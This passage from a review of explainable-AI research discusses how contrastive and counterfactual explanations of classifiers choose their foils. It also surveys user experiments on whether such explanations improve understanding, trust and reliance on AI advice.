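Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model that first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%). The researchers had to leave out the other 337 scenarios because participants had found at most one of the options acceptable. With 32 choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also built the model from the same data, and acknowledge that it needs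 testing on new people. The pilot used different people and different pairs, so we can't treat the rise from 63.81% to 84.37% as the model's improvement over nearness.

These participants were choosing advice. Both options in a pair correctly described changes that would have led to approval, and the researchers did not test which one taught people more about the classifier.

### Nearest changes or real examples?

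*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced an online game for testing whether people learn from counterfactuals. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on the mixture, and players have to discover the rule. After every two rounds, the game shows them what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. In the first experiment, players who saw these counterfactuals did better than players who saw no explanation.

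In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), the same researchers tested whether counterfactuals drawn from the training data are more helpful, as they expected. One group saw the nearest change that would have improved the result, while the other saw only mixtures that appeared in the training data. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and effort.

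The group that saw the nearest changes did better in the last two of the 12 rounds, when its packs were significantly larger (effect sizes 0.69 and 1.10), but the difference over the whole game was not significant (p = .112). The groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the explanations, whether they noticed inconsistencies, or how well they could identify which plants mattered. So players showed no sign of appreciating explanations that fit the data better, and those explanations may have hindered them.

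Kuhl and colleagues point out that someone who has never fed an alien has no reason to find one mixture more realistic than another. They suggest that players instead judged plausibility by similarity to what they had just fed the aliens, and cite experiments in which people found imagined events more plausible the more they resembled what happened. The students who edited digits, by contrast, knew what a 5 should look like. How well a counterfactual fits the data may therefore matter mainly to people who already know the subject. Kuhl and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that larger changes are harder to take in.

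*For Better or Worse* (2023) reports an experiment with 161 people that varied whether the counterfactual described a better or a worse result than the player's own. Players learned most from counterfactuals that described better results. Nearness, data fit and typicality do not distinguish between the two kinds.

### A realistic change can misdescribe the classifier

The nearest change shows where the decision boundary lies, whether or not the change looks plausible. From the answer "income 50, debt 15", our applicant learns that £10,000 more income would have been just enough. Giving the average approved person as the answer describes the bank's customers well, but that person scores 41 under the bank's rule, when 0 is enough, so our applicant can't tell how much of the change was necessary. Similarly, rotor blades show what makes a helicopter a helicopter, but half a blade might have been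 enough to change the network's label.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three methods turn a handwritten 9 into a "7". The image with the smallest change looks almost identical to the original, another looks like an adversarial example, and the one from Revise looks much more like a real 7. The classifier labels all three as 7s with high confidence. Most people would probably choose the Revise image as the most plausible, but like other images made with a generative network, it may not reflect what the classifier has learned.

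Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it fits what the classifier has learned about the foil class. To measure this, they start with random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the classifier's score for the foil, adding a little noise each time. They then calculate the counterfactual's average distance from the resulting inputs. Their own method, ECCCo, favours counterfactuals that the classifier treats as strong members of the foil class. The table shows results for a California house-price dataset, where lower numbers are better.

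| Classifier | Method | Distance from real members of the foil class | Distance from what the classifier has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | Nearest change | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| | Revise | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | Nearest change | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| | Revise | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

With ordinary networks, Revise produced the most realistic counterfactuals and ECCCo the most faithful ones. With networks that had also learned to model the data, the two methods did about equally well on both measures. Whether realism and faithfulness conflict therefore depends on the classifier. If it has learned something unrealistic about a class, a realistic counterfactual will hide that from the person who needs to know. The nearest change was the least faithful with both kinds of network, because faithfulness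 is measured against the class as a whole and the nearest change stops at the edge of the class.

Changing the classifier can also reduce the conflict. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train classifiers so that their counterfactuals become more realistic. A computed score of implausibility fell by about 6% for handwritten digits, about 10% for three datasets on housing and credit, and almost 60% for a simple artificial dataset, but did not change significantly for two other datasets. It is unclear whether people would notice these improvements, because computed scores matched people's ratings poorly in Liedeker and colleagues' study.

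## Whose alternative should serve as the foil?

The entomologist named her foil when she asked "why spider rather than beetle?", but people often just ask "why spider?". A program that gives contrastive answers must then get the foil from somewhere else. Its designers can have it use the classifier's second-ranked label, ask the user what she expected, predict what most people would have expected, or use a default such as "any other label". These sources can lead to quite different explanations of the same label.

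### One photograph, four foils

Suppose a program scores each label by counting the features in a photograph that match the label's row in Miller's table of arthropods. The photograph shows a bee beetle, a furry yellow and black beetle that looks like a small bumblebee. The program finds six legs, no stinger, two eyes, compound eyes and two wings, so "beetle" scores 5, "fly" 4, "bee" 2 and "spider" 1.

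The classifier's second choice is "fly". The entomologist found the photograph in a folder of spiders, so she expected "spider". Most people who saw a furry yellow and black insect would probably say "bee".

| Source of the foil | Foil | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's second choice | Fly | Two eyes instead of five |
| The user's stated expectation | Spider | Six legs instead of eight, two eyes instead of eight, compound eyes, two wings instead of none |
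| A prediction of what most people would say | Bee | No stinger, two eyes instead of five, two wings instead of four |
| A default | Any other label | All five features |

All four explanations are correct, but the one about flies is of little use to the entomologist, who never thought the animal was a fly. It would suit an engineer who wanted to know which label the classifier had nearly given.

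### What "rather than anything else" asks for

Miller, following Lipton, points out that asking "why beetle rather than not beetle?" again requires the explanation to give all the causes. The default has this problem, even though it looks neutral because nobody has to name or guess a foil.

An explanation of why a bee beetle is classified as a beetle rather than a fly can omit its six legs, because flies also have six. But if the foil is "any other label", the explanation has to include the legs, because spiders have eight, and the missing stinger, because bees have one. It can't omit any feature, because each one separates the beetle from at least one alternative.

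The default foil is also vague, like Lipton's question about the famine in India. In another of his examples, a runner could have lost a race in countless ways, so asking why he won rather than not winning doesn't specify which defeat to imagine unless the question names a rival.

When someone asks a question without naming a foil, designers can keep the explanation manageable by limiting the alternatives it covers. For his goal-driven agents, Winikoff considers only foils the agent could have chosen at the same decision point. He then combines the explanations for all of these foils, including a factor if it appears in any of them. That may leave only a few foils for a robot fetching coffee, but iNaturalist's classifier has so many labels that a combined explanation covering all the others would be useless.

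Counterfactual methods that accept any other label still give short answers, because they look for one change instead of ruling out all the alternatives. For the bee beetle, the smallest change is from two eyes to five, which turns "beetle" into "fly". The user therefore gets, in effect, the classifier's second choice as the foil.

### Foil trees

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, describe a method that accepts any foil and works with many types of classifier. It imitates the classifier near one input with a decision tree, then reads the explanation off the tree:

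1. The program takes the classifier's label as the fact. The foil is the label the user named or, if there is none, the second most likely label.
2. It collects or generates other inputs and labels them with the classifier.
3. It trains a decision tree to separate the foil from all other labels, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the original.
4. It finds the endpoint of the tree that the original input reaches, and the nearest endpoint that stands for the foil.
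5. It removes the conditions that the two paths share and merges any remaining ones that concern the same feature.

With "fly" as the foil for the bee beetle, the tree might first test whether the animal has a stinger, then whether it has more than three eyes, then whether it has more than six. The beetle has no stinger and no more than three eyes, so its path ends at the second test. An animal reaches "fly" if it has no stinger, more than three eyes and no more than six. The program removes the stinger condition because both paths share it, then merges the two eye conditions. The resulting explanation is that the label would have been "fly" if the animal had four to six eyes.

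The nearest endpoint is the one with the fewest questions between it and the original input. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that this endpoint may cover few inputs or mislabel many of those it covers, in which case a more distant endpoint would give a longer but more reliable explanation.

They tested the method with four types of classifier on public datasets about iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, although the datasets had 4 to 13 features. The trees' agreement with the classifiers averaged 0.93 out of 1. With three of the four diabetes classifiers, however, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, and so gave no explanation.

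These tests provide little evidence about which foil to use. The diabetes dataset has only two labels, so it allowed only one foil, and every test used the second most likely label as the foil. Van der Waa and colleagues admit that this may not be the contrast the user wants. They suggest letting users name the foil, or having the program learn from feedback which foils people ask about. They had not yet tested the explanations on people.

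### Inferring the foil from the situation

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* uses this story to introduce an experiment on how people work out an unstated foil.

The study used 15 short scenarios. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than inside, and Sally opens the window. One group decided which foil someone who asked "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind: Frank opening it, Sally leaving it closed, or Sally turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups saw the same alternatives but judged what could happen next, what was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Each group had about 50 people.

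The foils people chose correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with judgements of closeness (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). People therefore seem to update their idea of the foil once they know what happened. If they do the same with classifiers, neither the most similar label nor the label they would have given beforehand is the best guess at the foil.

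The evidence for this is indirect. The scenarios were about everyday actions, participants chose from three options, and there was no real questioner to confirm the answer. The three kinds of judgement also overlapped heavily, although the judgement of what could have happened instead was still the best predictor when the researchers analysed all three together.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenarios to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B chose the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two small models matched most people in 6 and 5 scenarios, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly, though newer models may be better at inferring it.

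A program that follows written rules offers more clues. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, built a tool that explains the behaviour of automated homes and offices. Its foils are actions the user may have expected from another rule. When one rule has acted and the user expected another, the tool scores each candidate on four factors:

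- how similar its conditions are to those of the rule that acted
- whether the user wrote it
- how often it has acted recently
- how often the tool has already explained it to the user

To measure similarity, the tool divides the number of conditions two rules share by the number of distinct conditions across both. Suppose the air conditioning came on because the room was above 25°C, someone was in it and it was summer, and another rule turns on a fan when the room is above 25°C and someone is in it. The rules share two of three conditions, so their similarity is 2/3. The tool then chooses the rule whose scores on the four factors come closest to the best available score for each. Herbold and colleagues tried it in four test scenarios, which show that it runs but not how often it correctly identifies what a user expected.

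Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, find foils in programs that store arguments and record which ones conflict. Their example comes from a Dutch police system for identifying fraudulent online shops. If the program concludes that a shop is fraudulent, one conflicting argument is that there should be no investigation, because the customer withdrew the complaint. This argument fails because the police know the owner. Another is that the shop's web address is officially registered, which fails because the registration has recently lapsed. Each conflicting argument can serve as a foil, so the program can find the possible foils without asking the user, whereas an image classifier has only scores and no record of conflicts.

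### Predicting what laypeople would choose

Buçinca and colleagues instead predicted the foil from how people think about the task. Participants in their experiment chose exercises for fictional people. For example, they chose the best of seven exercises for Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who is not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities.

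The researchers first built a model of an expert's judgement. The model scores an exercise by how well it matches a person's fitness, goals and preferences, weighting each of these. They learned the weights from 322 comparisons of two exercises, made by a specialist in kinesiology, the study of body movement.

To predict the foil, the researchers built a second model with the same structure as the first, using laypeople's answers. Twenty people each chose one exercise for each of five fictional characters. Each choice implied that the person preferred that exercise to six others, so the 100 choices gave 600 comparisons. The model correctly predicted 69% of comparisons by people whose answers it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%.

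The foil was the exercise that scored highest with the laypeople's weights, excluding the one the AI suggested. For Natalie, the AI suggested pilates and the foil was resistance training. In a test on 50 new characters, the AI's model and the laypeople's model agreed on the best exercise 60% of the time. When they agreed, the foil was the laypeople's second choice, so the method predicts the most likely mistake, which is not always the most likely answer.

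The program then subtracted the foil's score from the fact's score on each dimension, using the expert's weights for both. Suppose the weighted scores for Natalie are as follows.

| Dimension | Pilates (fact) | Resistance training (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Indoor activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The contrastive explanation leaves out indoor activity, where the difference is zero. According to the explanation, resistance training may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation covers intensity, goals and preferences without mentioning another exercise. GPT-4 wrote both kinds of explanation and added relevant facts, for example that pilates lengthens the muscles.

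The laypeople's weights determine which exercise is the foil but are not used in the subtraction. The explanation therefore addresses a likely mistake without identifying the reasoning behind it. Someone who chose resistance training for Natalie because they overlooked her wish to be flexible would get the same explanation as someone who thought resistance training would make her flexible.

### Did the predicted foil help?

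Participants answered five questions without AI, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more without AI. The researchers recruited 800 people and analysed the results of 628. The table shows the share of correct answers to the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Support during the 14 questions | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 |
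| One-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02, d = 0.35). The researchers had planned this comparison and corrected the p-value for the number of tests, so it is better evidence than most results on contrastive explanations so far. The effect is modest, about 0.4 of a question out of five.

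It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting the foil. The advantage over a random foil was marginal (p = .09, d = 0.26). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise from the list usually suited the character in some way, so it was still worth considering. They expect a larger difference in medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd. But people given random foils scored only 0.02 higher than people given one-sided explanations, so there is little sign that a contrast with a random alternative helps.

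The group whose own choice served as the foil scored 0.43, not significantly different from either the predicted-foil group or the one-sided group. It should have scored highest if the best foil is the one a person has in mind. One possible reason it didn't is that participants whose choice matched the AI's suggestion saw a one-sided explanation, because there was nothing to contrast. People without help chose the best exercise about 30% of the time, so such matches were probably fairly common. There was also some evidence that the own-choice group learned, since their first choices improved over the 14 questions, while the choices of people with no AI did not improve significantly overall.

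People asked to choose first also felt less competent, less free to make their own decisions and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil from the start. A predicted foil may therefore be preferable even if people learn no more from it than from their own.

The experiment did not test the classifier's second choice as the foil, although it is the easiest alternative to obtain. In a separate check on simulated characters, the predicted foil matched the expert model's second choice about 63% of the time. Using the second choice might therefore provide much of the benefit without collecting any data from laypeople, but only a direct comparison could settle this.

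The comparison with no AI is weaker than it looks because the researchers applied their exclusion rule only to the groups with AI. They removed people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time. Any such people in the no-AI group stayed in and may have lowered its average. This is less of a problem for the comparison between predicted foils and one-sided explanations, because the same rule applied to both groups.

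Predicted foils did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw predicted foils or one-sided explanations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and it was wrong on four of the 14 questions. On those questions, it suggested the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the foil was their next most likely mistake, so both options were wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether a contrast would help people reject bad advice when the foil is the right answer.

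It also measured how well participants learned the task, not how well they understood a classifier. Participants learned which exercises suit which people, but nobody asked them to predict what the AI would suggest for a new character. The last five questions came straight after the others, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

### Foils for individuals

Buçinca and colleagues used one model of laypeople for everyone, although people's choices varied a lot for some characters. They suggest that a model of each person's reasoning would predict better foils and lead to more learning. People may also differ in how much they benefit from contrasts. After explanations with predicted foils, people who had scored high on a questionnaire about willingness to consider other views got 52% of answers right, compared with 42% for low scorers (p = .01). After one-sided explanations, the two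 groups scored about the same.

A personal model could learn from a doctor's past decisions, but a new user has no such record. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) instead prompts a language model to act as a reasoning coach. The model has to predict the learner's likely foil, explain how it differs from the learner's own reasoning, and address common misconceptions. This needs no training data, but the model may guess the wrong foil. The prompt also asks for counterarguments, so if learners improved, it would be hard to tell whether the foils or the counterarguments helped.

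## Do these explanations improve understanding? The experiments

Researchers have rarely tested their methods for generating counterfactual explanations on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, surveyed 117 papers on the subject and found that 36 (31%) included a study with users. Researchers tested the method they proposed with users in 25 papers (21%), and compared it with another method in only seven.

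Later authors often misreport these figures. For example, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7% of papers proposing a method included any test on users. The share was actually about a quarter, and the 7% refers to comparisons between methods.

Keane and colleagues also criticise many of the studies for having too few participants or poor statistics. Most of the studies reported some benefit from counterfactual explanations, but more careful experiments have found small benefits or none.

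### Predicting what the system will do

Lim, Dey and Avrahami reported one of the earliest experiments in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). They showed more than 200 people how a system behaved and gave different groups different explanations: why the system had acted as it did, why it had not acted in some other way, how to get a particular result from it, or what it would do if its inputs were different. According to Keane and colleagues, all four kinds improved people's performance compared with no explanation.

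Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, report that "why" answers improved people's understanding more than contrastive "why not" answers. Later authors disagree about which of the four kinds of answer was counterfactual. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, use the word for the "what if" answers, while Delaney and colleagues use it for the "why not" answers. Both groups say that the kind they call counterfactual did no better than the others.

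Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 of their predictions of what two neural networks would output. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks misclassified half of the test inputs, so a participant who gave the true label each time would score 50%.

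Participants made their predictions once without explanations and again with them. In a memory test, they studied 16 examples and then predicted the labels of new inputs without looking back at the examples. In an edit test, they saw an input and its label, then predicted the label of an altered version of that input. In the round with explanations, they could still see the explanation of the original label while predicting the new one.

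Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. The counterfactual kind showed a series of small edits that eventually changed the label, and the network's score after each edit. Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged about 63% accuracy for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
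|---|---|---|
| LIME (feature attribution) | 1.0 (p = .834) | 11.3 (p = .014) |
| A rule that nearly always gives the same label | 1.7 (p = .704) | 5.0 (p = .234) |
| A similar case known to the network | 3.7 (p = .421) | 1.7 (p = .711) |
| Counterfactual edits | −1.9 (p = .756) | 5.3 (p = .271) |
| All four combined | 3.8 (p = .486) | 0.3 (p = .952) |

When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by dataset, only LIME produced a significant gain, and only for incomes. When they grouped the results by test, similar cases improved accuracy in the edit test by 9.5 points (p = .032). Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

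The counterfactual edits did not help significantly even in the edit test (2.5 points, p = .667), where we might expect them to be most useful. One example suggests why. The network had given a positive label to the line "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The explanation showed that the label would become negative if "bittersweet" became "sappy", "form" became "link" and "rich" became "unique". Participants had to predict the label of a version containing "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". To use the explanation, they had to guess whether the network treated "teary" like "sappy" and "vibrant" like "unique". Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen explanations of one kind or another.

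### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on 127 people using a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: the amount of alcohol, the person's weight, their gender, how long they had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group saw only a statement that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations.

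| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The group with counterfactual explanations correctly predicted about 4 more of the 80 questions than the control group, a significant difference (p = .003). The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a d of nearly 0.6, a medium effect, although the paper reports 0.22. The advantage did not differ significantly between the two halves of the experiment, so there is no sign that it disappeared once the explanations stopped.

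Counterfactual explanations were not significantly better than causal ones (p = .245). People found them more satisfying (p = .002) and trusted the app more when it used them (p < .001), but these differences arose mainly because the causal explanations scored so badly. Neither rating for counterfactual explanations was significantly higher than in the control group, which had no explanations.

The comparison between counterfactual and causal explanations was also uneven. "3 units instead of 4" gives two numbers, one on each side of the limit, while "because he drank 4 units" gives only one. Any advantage of the counterfactual explanation might therefore have come from the extra number.

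Psychologists later ran a fairer comparison with 177 people, in which the counterfactual explanations used only "more" or "fewer" units and the causal ones "many" or "few". People still rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the app's answers (p = .71).

The result changed when another 173 people had to decide whether they themselves would be prepared to drive. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often overall. They did better on cases under the limit, but people who had seen causal explanations did better on cases over it. Counterfactual explanations of safe cases and causal explanations of unsafe cases both mention being over the limit. The mention of danger may therefore have helped, regardless of the type of explanation.

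Warren, Byrne and Keane studied the subject again in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems (Extended Paper)* (2024). A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), describes two further experiments with 136 and 211 people. It concludes that counterfactual explanations improve understanding and are slightly better than causal ones.

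### One change or a range of changes?

Röber and colleagues tested whether a range of values is more useful than a single counterfactual. They recruited 236 people and used an AI that estimated house prices from ten features, such as living area, number of bathrooms and year of construction.

The AI outputs a price rather than a label, so this is not classification. The explanations still resembled those for a classifier, because they described changes that would lower the estimate by €50,000. A single counterfactual might be that the estimate would have been €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square metres of living space. A range might be between 90 and 100 square metres.

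Each participant was in one of four groups. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or ranges. In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's estimate and their group's explanation, if any, and guessed each one's true price. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed the size of their errors compared with no explanation, on a standardised scale. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

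| Explanation | Change in error | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance scores | −0.097 | .163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | .079 |
| Range | −0.164 | below .05 |

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences among the three kinds of explanation, yet they conclude that their results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the others. Ranges beat no explanation and single counterfactuals narrowly failed to, but the two results were close. The experiment therefore supports ranges over no explanation, but does not establish whether they are better than single counterfactuals.

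This part of the experiment also probably did not measure understanding. People could see the AI's estimate, and they generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI. They could therefore improve by moving their guesses closer to the AI's estimate, without knowing how the AI had reached it.

The second part was a better test. Participants saw 20 more houses without the AI's estimates and predicted both the true price and the AI's estimate. Afterwards they saw the right answers and their group's explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either prediction, so the experiment did not show that any kind of explanation helped people predict the AI's estimates.

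In the third part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations (p < .01). This difference disappeared for the half of the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten features.

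Röber and colleagues treat choosing the AI as a sign of trust. Choosing it was often sensible, but they did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether ranges helped people recognise when to rely on it. They also found that men made larger errors than women and chose the AI less often, which they had not planned to study and could not explain.

### Following advice that is wrong

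Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people reject bad advice. Healthy participants imagined they had type 1 diabetes and used a program that advised on their insulin dose. Some saw rules, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it were above 30. Others saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the alternative had proved correct. A control group saw no explanation.

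The researchers expected rules to improve understanding, because rules make the decision boundary explicit. They expected examples to be more persuasive, because a past success might give people confidence in the advice.

Rules slightly improved understanding. But both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the program's advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

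Later summaries differ on what had improved. Van der Waa and colleagues defined understanding as knowing how the system would behave in a new situation and why. According to Warren and colleagues, people who saw rules were better at identifying the feature that decided the advice and felt they understood the program better, but they were no better at predicting its advice. If so, people learned which feature mattered but not the cutoff value, even though the rules stated it.

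Neither kind of explanation improved decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues think this is because each gives details about one piece of advice but not the reasoning behind it. A patient who knows that the dose depends on the temperature still doesn't know why, so she can't tell when the program is wrong. In the exercise experiment too, contrastive explanations taught people something but did not stop them from following bad advice.

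Si and colleagues had more success against overreliance in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). People judging whether claims were true tended to believe a language model's explanation even when it was wrong. The researchers then had the model explain both why each claim might be true and why it might be false. Reading both sides reduced overreliance, but people who did so were not significantly more accurate than those who used search results instead.

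A contrastive explanation of an insulin dose describes why the program recommended that dose over the alternative, so it still supports the program's choice. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations gave reasons for each answer and left people to choose. That may be why they reduced overreliance, but it also means they reveal little about how the model reached its own answer.

### What people say they understand and prefer

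Delaney and colleagues describe a much larger experiment by Cai and colleagues (2019), who asked 1,150 people to draw everyday objects, such as an avocado, for a program to identify. Some then saw other drawings of the object they had meant to draw, while others saw similar drawings of different objects, such as pears and potatoes. Everyone rated how well they understood the program and how capable they thought it was.

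The explanations made a difference only when the program had misidentified the drawing. In those cases, examples from the intended class improved people's ratings, but examples from rival classes did not. Cai and colleagues suspected that the rival examples were too surprising. Delaney and colleagues suggest that seeing up to three rival classes at once may have confused people.

Whether this is evidence against contrastive explanations depends on which class is the foil. If someone draws an avocado and the program labels it "pear", they would naturally ask "why pear rather than avocado?", which makes "avocado" the foil. The examples that helped were therefore drawings from the foil class, which let people compare their own drawing with what the program recognizes as an avocado. A drawing of a potato would not help them answer that question.

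In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) studied which explanations people prefer. They interviewed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, about six confusing scenes in an automated home or office. The system followed written rules, so the study did not involve a classifier. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation.

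Participants preferred neither causal nor counterfactual explanations overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often, but also last more often. On a questionnaire, they rated the language of the causal explanations as much clearer (4.24 against 2.94), but rated the content of the two kinds about the same (3.53 against 3.65). They tended to prefer causal explanations when short of time, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system was doing.

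These preferences may depend on the particular sentences as much as on the kind of explanation. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual explanation was that they would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector. The two explanations involve different causes, and people could learn how to get more light only from the second. The study had only 17 participants and the paper gives no p-values, so it is best to treat the results as ideas to test in a larger study.

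### Are counterfactual explanations too much work?

Some researchers suspect that counterfactual explanations help less than expected because they take more effort to follow. To understand that John would have been under the limit with 3 units, a listener has to imagine him under the limit while remembering that he was over it. Warren and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual statement, but only one when they heard a causal statement.

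Other evidence for this is less direct. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people took longer and made more mistakes on tasks with counterfactual questions. In another, by Lucic and colleagues, people were worse at finding a change that would alter a prediction than at making the prediction themselves. But participants in these experiments had to work out the effect of a change or find one, which a counterfactual explanation would have done for them.

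The experiments on explanations show little sign that counterfactual explanations take extra effort. In the drink-driving experiment, people who saw counterfactual explanations predicted at least as well as people who saw causal ones. In the house-price experiment, the two groups given counterfactual explanations and the group given feature scores all took about 25 minutes. Effort may explain why Trapp and colleagues' participants preferred causal explanations when they were in a hurry, but it does not explain why counterfactual explanations often fail to improve predictions.

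### Categories, numbers and familiar subjects

The kind of feature in the explanation may matter too. Two of the features in the drink-driving app were categories (gender and a full or empty stomach), and the other three were numbers. When Warren and colleagues asked participants to base a prediction on a particular feature, participants were more accurate with categories than with numbers. The largest differences were between gender and weight and between gender and drinking time (d = 0.96 for both). Participants also improved on categories between the first 40 cases and the last 40, but not on numbers.

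This is a large effect, but it doesn't explain why counterfactual explanations work in some experiments and not in others. The pattern did not differ significantly between groups (p = .335), including the group that saw no explanations. Categorical features therefore seem to make a system easier to learn with or without an explanation. This may simply be because each had only two values, while the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different drinking times.

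Warren and colleagues suggest that advice might be clearer if it used categories, for example by telling an applicant to move her credit score from "bad" to "good". However, categories are less precise than numbers. If a bank told our loan applicant that it would have approved her with "low" debt, she would understand at once but would not know that she had to repay £5,000.

Familiarity with the subject has a similar effect. The psychologists who ran the fairer comparison also tested a version of the drink-driving app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, with the same numbers and logic but unfamiliar technical names for the features. People predicted 66% of the answers correctly for the drink-driving app and 56% for the chemical one, and the type of explanation, counterfactual or causal, made no difference in either case.

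In another experiment, the psychologists reversed all the app's decisions, so that it was always wrong. People who had studied 16 of these decisions then correctly predicted only 42% of the drink-driving app's answers, which is worse than guessing. With the chemical app they got 52%. For the drink-driving app, they were evidently answering from what they already knew about alcohol, even though the decisions they had studied followed a different pattern.

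When a system is usually right about a subject people know, participants can often predict its output without understanding how it works. In the drink-driving experiment, a participant who predicts that a small man will be over the limit after eight drinks may have learned how the app works, or may just know about drinking. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how well anyone understood the app. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by including equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

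### Could a small benefit explain the mixed results?

An experiment with few participants can easily miss a real benefit. Hase and Bansal had only about four people for each combination of dataset and explanation. For the counterfactual edits, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11 for film reviews, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 15 for incomes. Both ranges include the gain of 4.6 points that Warren and colleagues found, so the two experiments do not contradict each other, even though only Warren and colleagues found a significant benefit.

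By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 / d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, where d is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. In the drink-driving experiment, the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was about d = 0.26, which would take more than 230 people per group to detect, but Warren and colleagues had about 42. Röber and colleagues had about 59 per group, enough to reliably detect only a d of 0.52 or more. The experiment that taught people to tell birds apart also had too few people per group.

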